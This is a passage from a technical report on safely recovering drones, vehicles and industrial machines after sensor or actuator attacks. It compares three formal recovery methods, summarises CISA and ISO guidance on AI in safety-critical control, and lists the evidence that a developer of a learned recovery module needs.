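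The method allows for the error by planning with smaller safe and target sets. In one example, a motor's speed has to stay between 0 and 10 radians per second, and the method plans for 1 to 9. With a possible error of 11.6, the safe range would be empty and the method would find no commands. The guarantee applies only to the commands the method finds. The method also fails if the system is already so close to the unsafe states that no time remains to recover.

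In simulation, the method recovered all five test systems from falsified, delayed and replayed readings. For one of them, a turning vehicle, the alarm came 1.6 seconds after the attack began, which left a deadline of three to five control steps, or 60 to 100 milliseconds. The earlier method by Kong and colleagues missed this deadline when the readings were falsified. The theory assumes that the commands are ready immediately, but the experiments included the real computing time of 0.7 to 11 milliseconds, which was always shorter than one control step.

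The starting state needs the most scrutiny. The method assumes that the detector supplies the time the attack began and that the state stored just before then is correct. In the vehicle's delay test, the calculated range of present states was about a thousandth of a millimetre per second wide. This is defensible for that vehicle because, as with the Lego vehicle, errors in the stored state soon become negligible. A drone's position error persists, so a range this narrow would exclude the drone's true position if the stored one were a millimetre off. The designer can choose a wider range, but has to decide how much contamination of the stored state to allow for.

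A developer could use the same calculation as a shield for a learned policy, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. The shield would reject any command that left no safe sequence of commands afterwards, and would instead follow the last safe sequence it had found. A badly trained or backdoored policy could still waste time, but it couldn't put the system in an unrecoverable state as long as the model and starting state were right.

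### The best available chance

Wind and sensor noise have no firm upper limit. If a designer assumes a very large limit, the calculated deadline comes so early that no recovery can meet it. In tests for the 2024 paper, an older method with a firm guarantee found no solution for a real robotic vehicle and left it in the opposite lane.

The method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 doesn't promise certainty. It looks for the commands with the highest probability of bringing the system into the target set. The target has to be a strip, such as a range of altitudes, and the noise has to follow a Gaussian distribution. In a linear system, the commands then move the average of the possible states but don't change their spread. For each number of steps up to a limit, the algorithm finds the commands that bring the average closest to the middle of the strip, and then picks the number of steps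 with the highest probability

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{b-m}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{a-m}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the edges of the strip, $m$ is the average, $\sigma$ is the spread, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The paper proves that the method is sound and complete. "Sound" here means only that no other commands would have a higher probability, and "complete" means only that the method always produces an answer. In a motor example, the best probability was 91.9%, but the method would still have been sound and complete if it had been 5%. A safety argument should therefore quote the probability itself.

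The 2024 formula also optimises only for where the system ends up. Unlike the 2020 method, it does not exclude unsafe states along the way, so a car with an excellent chance of reaching the road shoulder could in principle hit another car on the way.

A wrong starting state makes the calculated probability wrong too. The motor's target range was 3.8 to 4.2 radians per second. If the average was in the middle of that range, a probability of 91.9% implies a standard deviation of about 0.115. If contaminated data shifted the true average by 0.3, the real chance of success would fall to about 19%, but the software would still calculate 91.9%.

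Without any live sensor readings, the method brought a simulated drone and a real robotic vehicle into the target set in 80% of runs, a simulated car in all runs, and a group of linear systems in 88%. When it could also use readings from unaffected sensors, the rate was 100% for all three vehicles and 96% for the linear systems. That gain requires a detector that correctly identifies the attacked sensors, because the method keeps using readings from any the detector misses.

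The team also tested false alarms. The drone always returned to its height, and the linear systems ended in the target set in 97% of runs. That may be good enough for an operator who gets one false alarm a year. But if an attacker can cause 20, and each independently has a 3% chance of missing the target set, the chance of at least one miss is 46%. A miss isn't necessarily an accident, but the safety argument has to cover what happens after one.

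### Recovery paths closed to the attacker

*Robust Recovery and Control* (2025) presents a method for machines, such as sorting lines, that move between a limited number of distinct states. The assumed attacker can trigger certain actuators even when the controller has forbidden it. The method classifies a state as vulnerable if such an actuator could act there. It then searches for recovery paths that contain no vulnerable or unsafe states and along which no uncontrollable event leads to one. If an event diverts the system onto another route, that route must meet the same conditions.

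To find the paths, the method deletes all vulnerable and unsafe states from the model of the system after an attack. It then works backwards, deleting every state from which the controller can no longer be certain of reaching safety. Recovery is always possible if every state in which an attack could be detected remains in the model. Otherwise, the developer knows before deployment that some attacks would leave no protected path back to safety.

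The case study is a miniature factory with two pneumatic pushers that sort red and blue parts. If the attacker controls one pusher, the line can always recover. For example, when the attacker pushes a blue part into the red buffer, the gripper removes it for manual sorting, and the line then avoids the pushers. If the attacker controls both, recovery isn't always possible, because the only way to return a misdirected red part depends on a pusher that is also under attack. The developer can find this shared cause by analysing the model, without running any trials.

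A different set of assumptions supports each guarantee:

| Method | Guarantee | Model | Starting state | Sensors and detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline method (2020) | If it finds commands, they reach the target in time and avoid unsafe states | Linear, with a known limit on its error at each step | A correct stored state from before the attack | All readings may be false, but the detector must estimate when the attack began |
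| Probability method (2024) | No other commands have a better chance of reaching the target | Linear or repeatedly linearised, with Gaussian noise | A correct stored state, and a correct estimate of its uncertainty | Works without live sensors, or with those that the detector correctly clears |
| Protected paths (2025) | The system reaches a region where the attacker can't interfere again | A complete list of states and events, and of the actuators open to attack | The state in which the controller notices the attack | The controller observes events correctly and notices the attack at once |

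All of them also require recovery software that works as designed. The first two need actuators that carry out its commands, while the last covers only actuator attacks and leaves sensor attacks to future work.

*Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* reduces the need for an alarm. Its method checks during operation whether a linear system would still be safe if a stealthy sensor attack were under way. The paper evaluates the method on the Tennessee–Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. A likely drawback is that a system that acts on the possibility of an attack will sometimes start recovery when there is no attack.

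### What standards and official guidance ask for

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment in places such as power stations and water works. The US agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate wrote it in collaboration with the other seven. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary. It advises operators to make sure that any process run with AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for doing so. It also advises them to add the ways the AI could fail, and the steps for bypassing or replacing it, to their safety and incident procedures.

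This advice is about plants falling back from AI to another system. A learned recovery module is itself the fallback, so a developer who follows the guidance needs something simpler behind it, such as a fixed landing routine or a conventional shutdown. The agencies don't rule out learned components as fallbacks. Their examples of AI on local controllers include small trained models that help maintain a known safe state.

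CISA and its partners also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. A person can't approve a recovery that has to finish in 60 milliseconds, but could approve the module's permitted actions in advance or decide what to do once the system has reached a safe holding state.

The guidance is blunter about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It concerns industrial systems rather than drones, but choosing an emergency landing site is a safety decision by any ordinary definition.

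A safety argument should also compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose one flight in 10,000 is attacked, and the detector catches 95% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 1% of normal flights. Over 10,000 flights, it would raise about 100 false alarms and one true alarm. About 99% of recoveries would then start on healthy drones, so the module's behavior on healthy drones could affect the accident rate more than its behavior during an attack.

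For cars, the closest document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). It applies to safety-related systems with AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. It describes properties of AI systems, mainly machine learning, that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. A summary of the draft also mentions architectural measures to control and mitigate failures, and a fallback would be one of these.

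UL Solutions, a certification company, illustrates the approach with an animal that a trained model fails to detect. The animal is a triggering condition, which exposes an existing weakness. A misleading sign could also be described as a triggering condition. But while developers can estimate how often animals appear on a road, an attacker decides where and how often the sign appears.

Among older standards on related subjects, ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles, IEC 61511 covers safety systems in process plants, and IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems. A learned recovery module involves safety, security and machine learning, so its developer will probably have to combine several documents. CISA and its partners note that current AI standards mostly suit office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety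 standards of critical infrastructure.

### Claims that need evidence

A developer who relies on a learned recovery module should be able to support these claims:

- The alarm comes early enough. The evidence should show how much time and space remain when it sounds, under attacks designed to use them up. An average detection time isn't enough.
- The recovery rate applies to the attacks that the detector actually catches. The developer should report it for each class of attack and include the detector's real delays in the tests.
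- The module can tolerate errors in its starting state. Some test attacks should last longer than the storage window, so that the stored data are contaminated when recovery begins.
- A new attacker, trained against the finished module, hasn't found a way to defeat it. The report should state the attacker's access, its training time and the number of separate searches.
- The developer knows everything that the main system and the recovery module share, including sensors, training data, processors, communication links and actuators, and has tested what happens when each one fails.
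- Nobody has tampered with the training data, the simulator or the parameters. A digital signature supports this only for the time after signing.
- The conditions of any formal guarantee hold in the places where the system will operate. For the deadline method, this means measuring the model's error in wind, with different loads and with worn parts.
- Unnecessary recoveries do little harm, even when an attacker triggers them repeatedly.
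- Something simpler takes over if the module fails or finds no solution, and it doesn't need the sensor or link whose loss caused the problem.
- The system has a reason to trust a sensor again before it returns to normal operation. Readings that look normal aren't sufficient.
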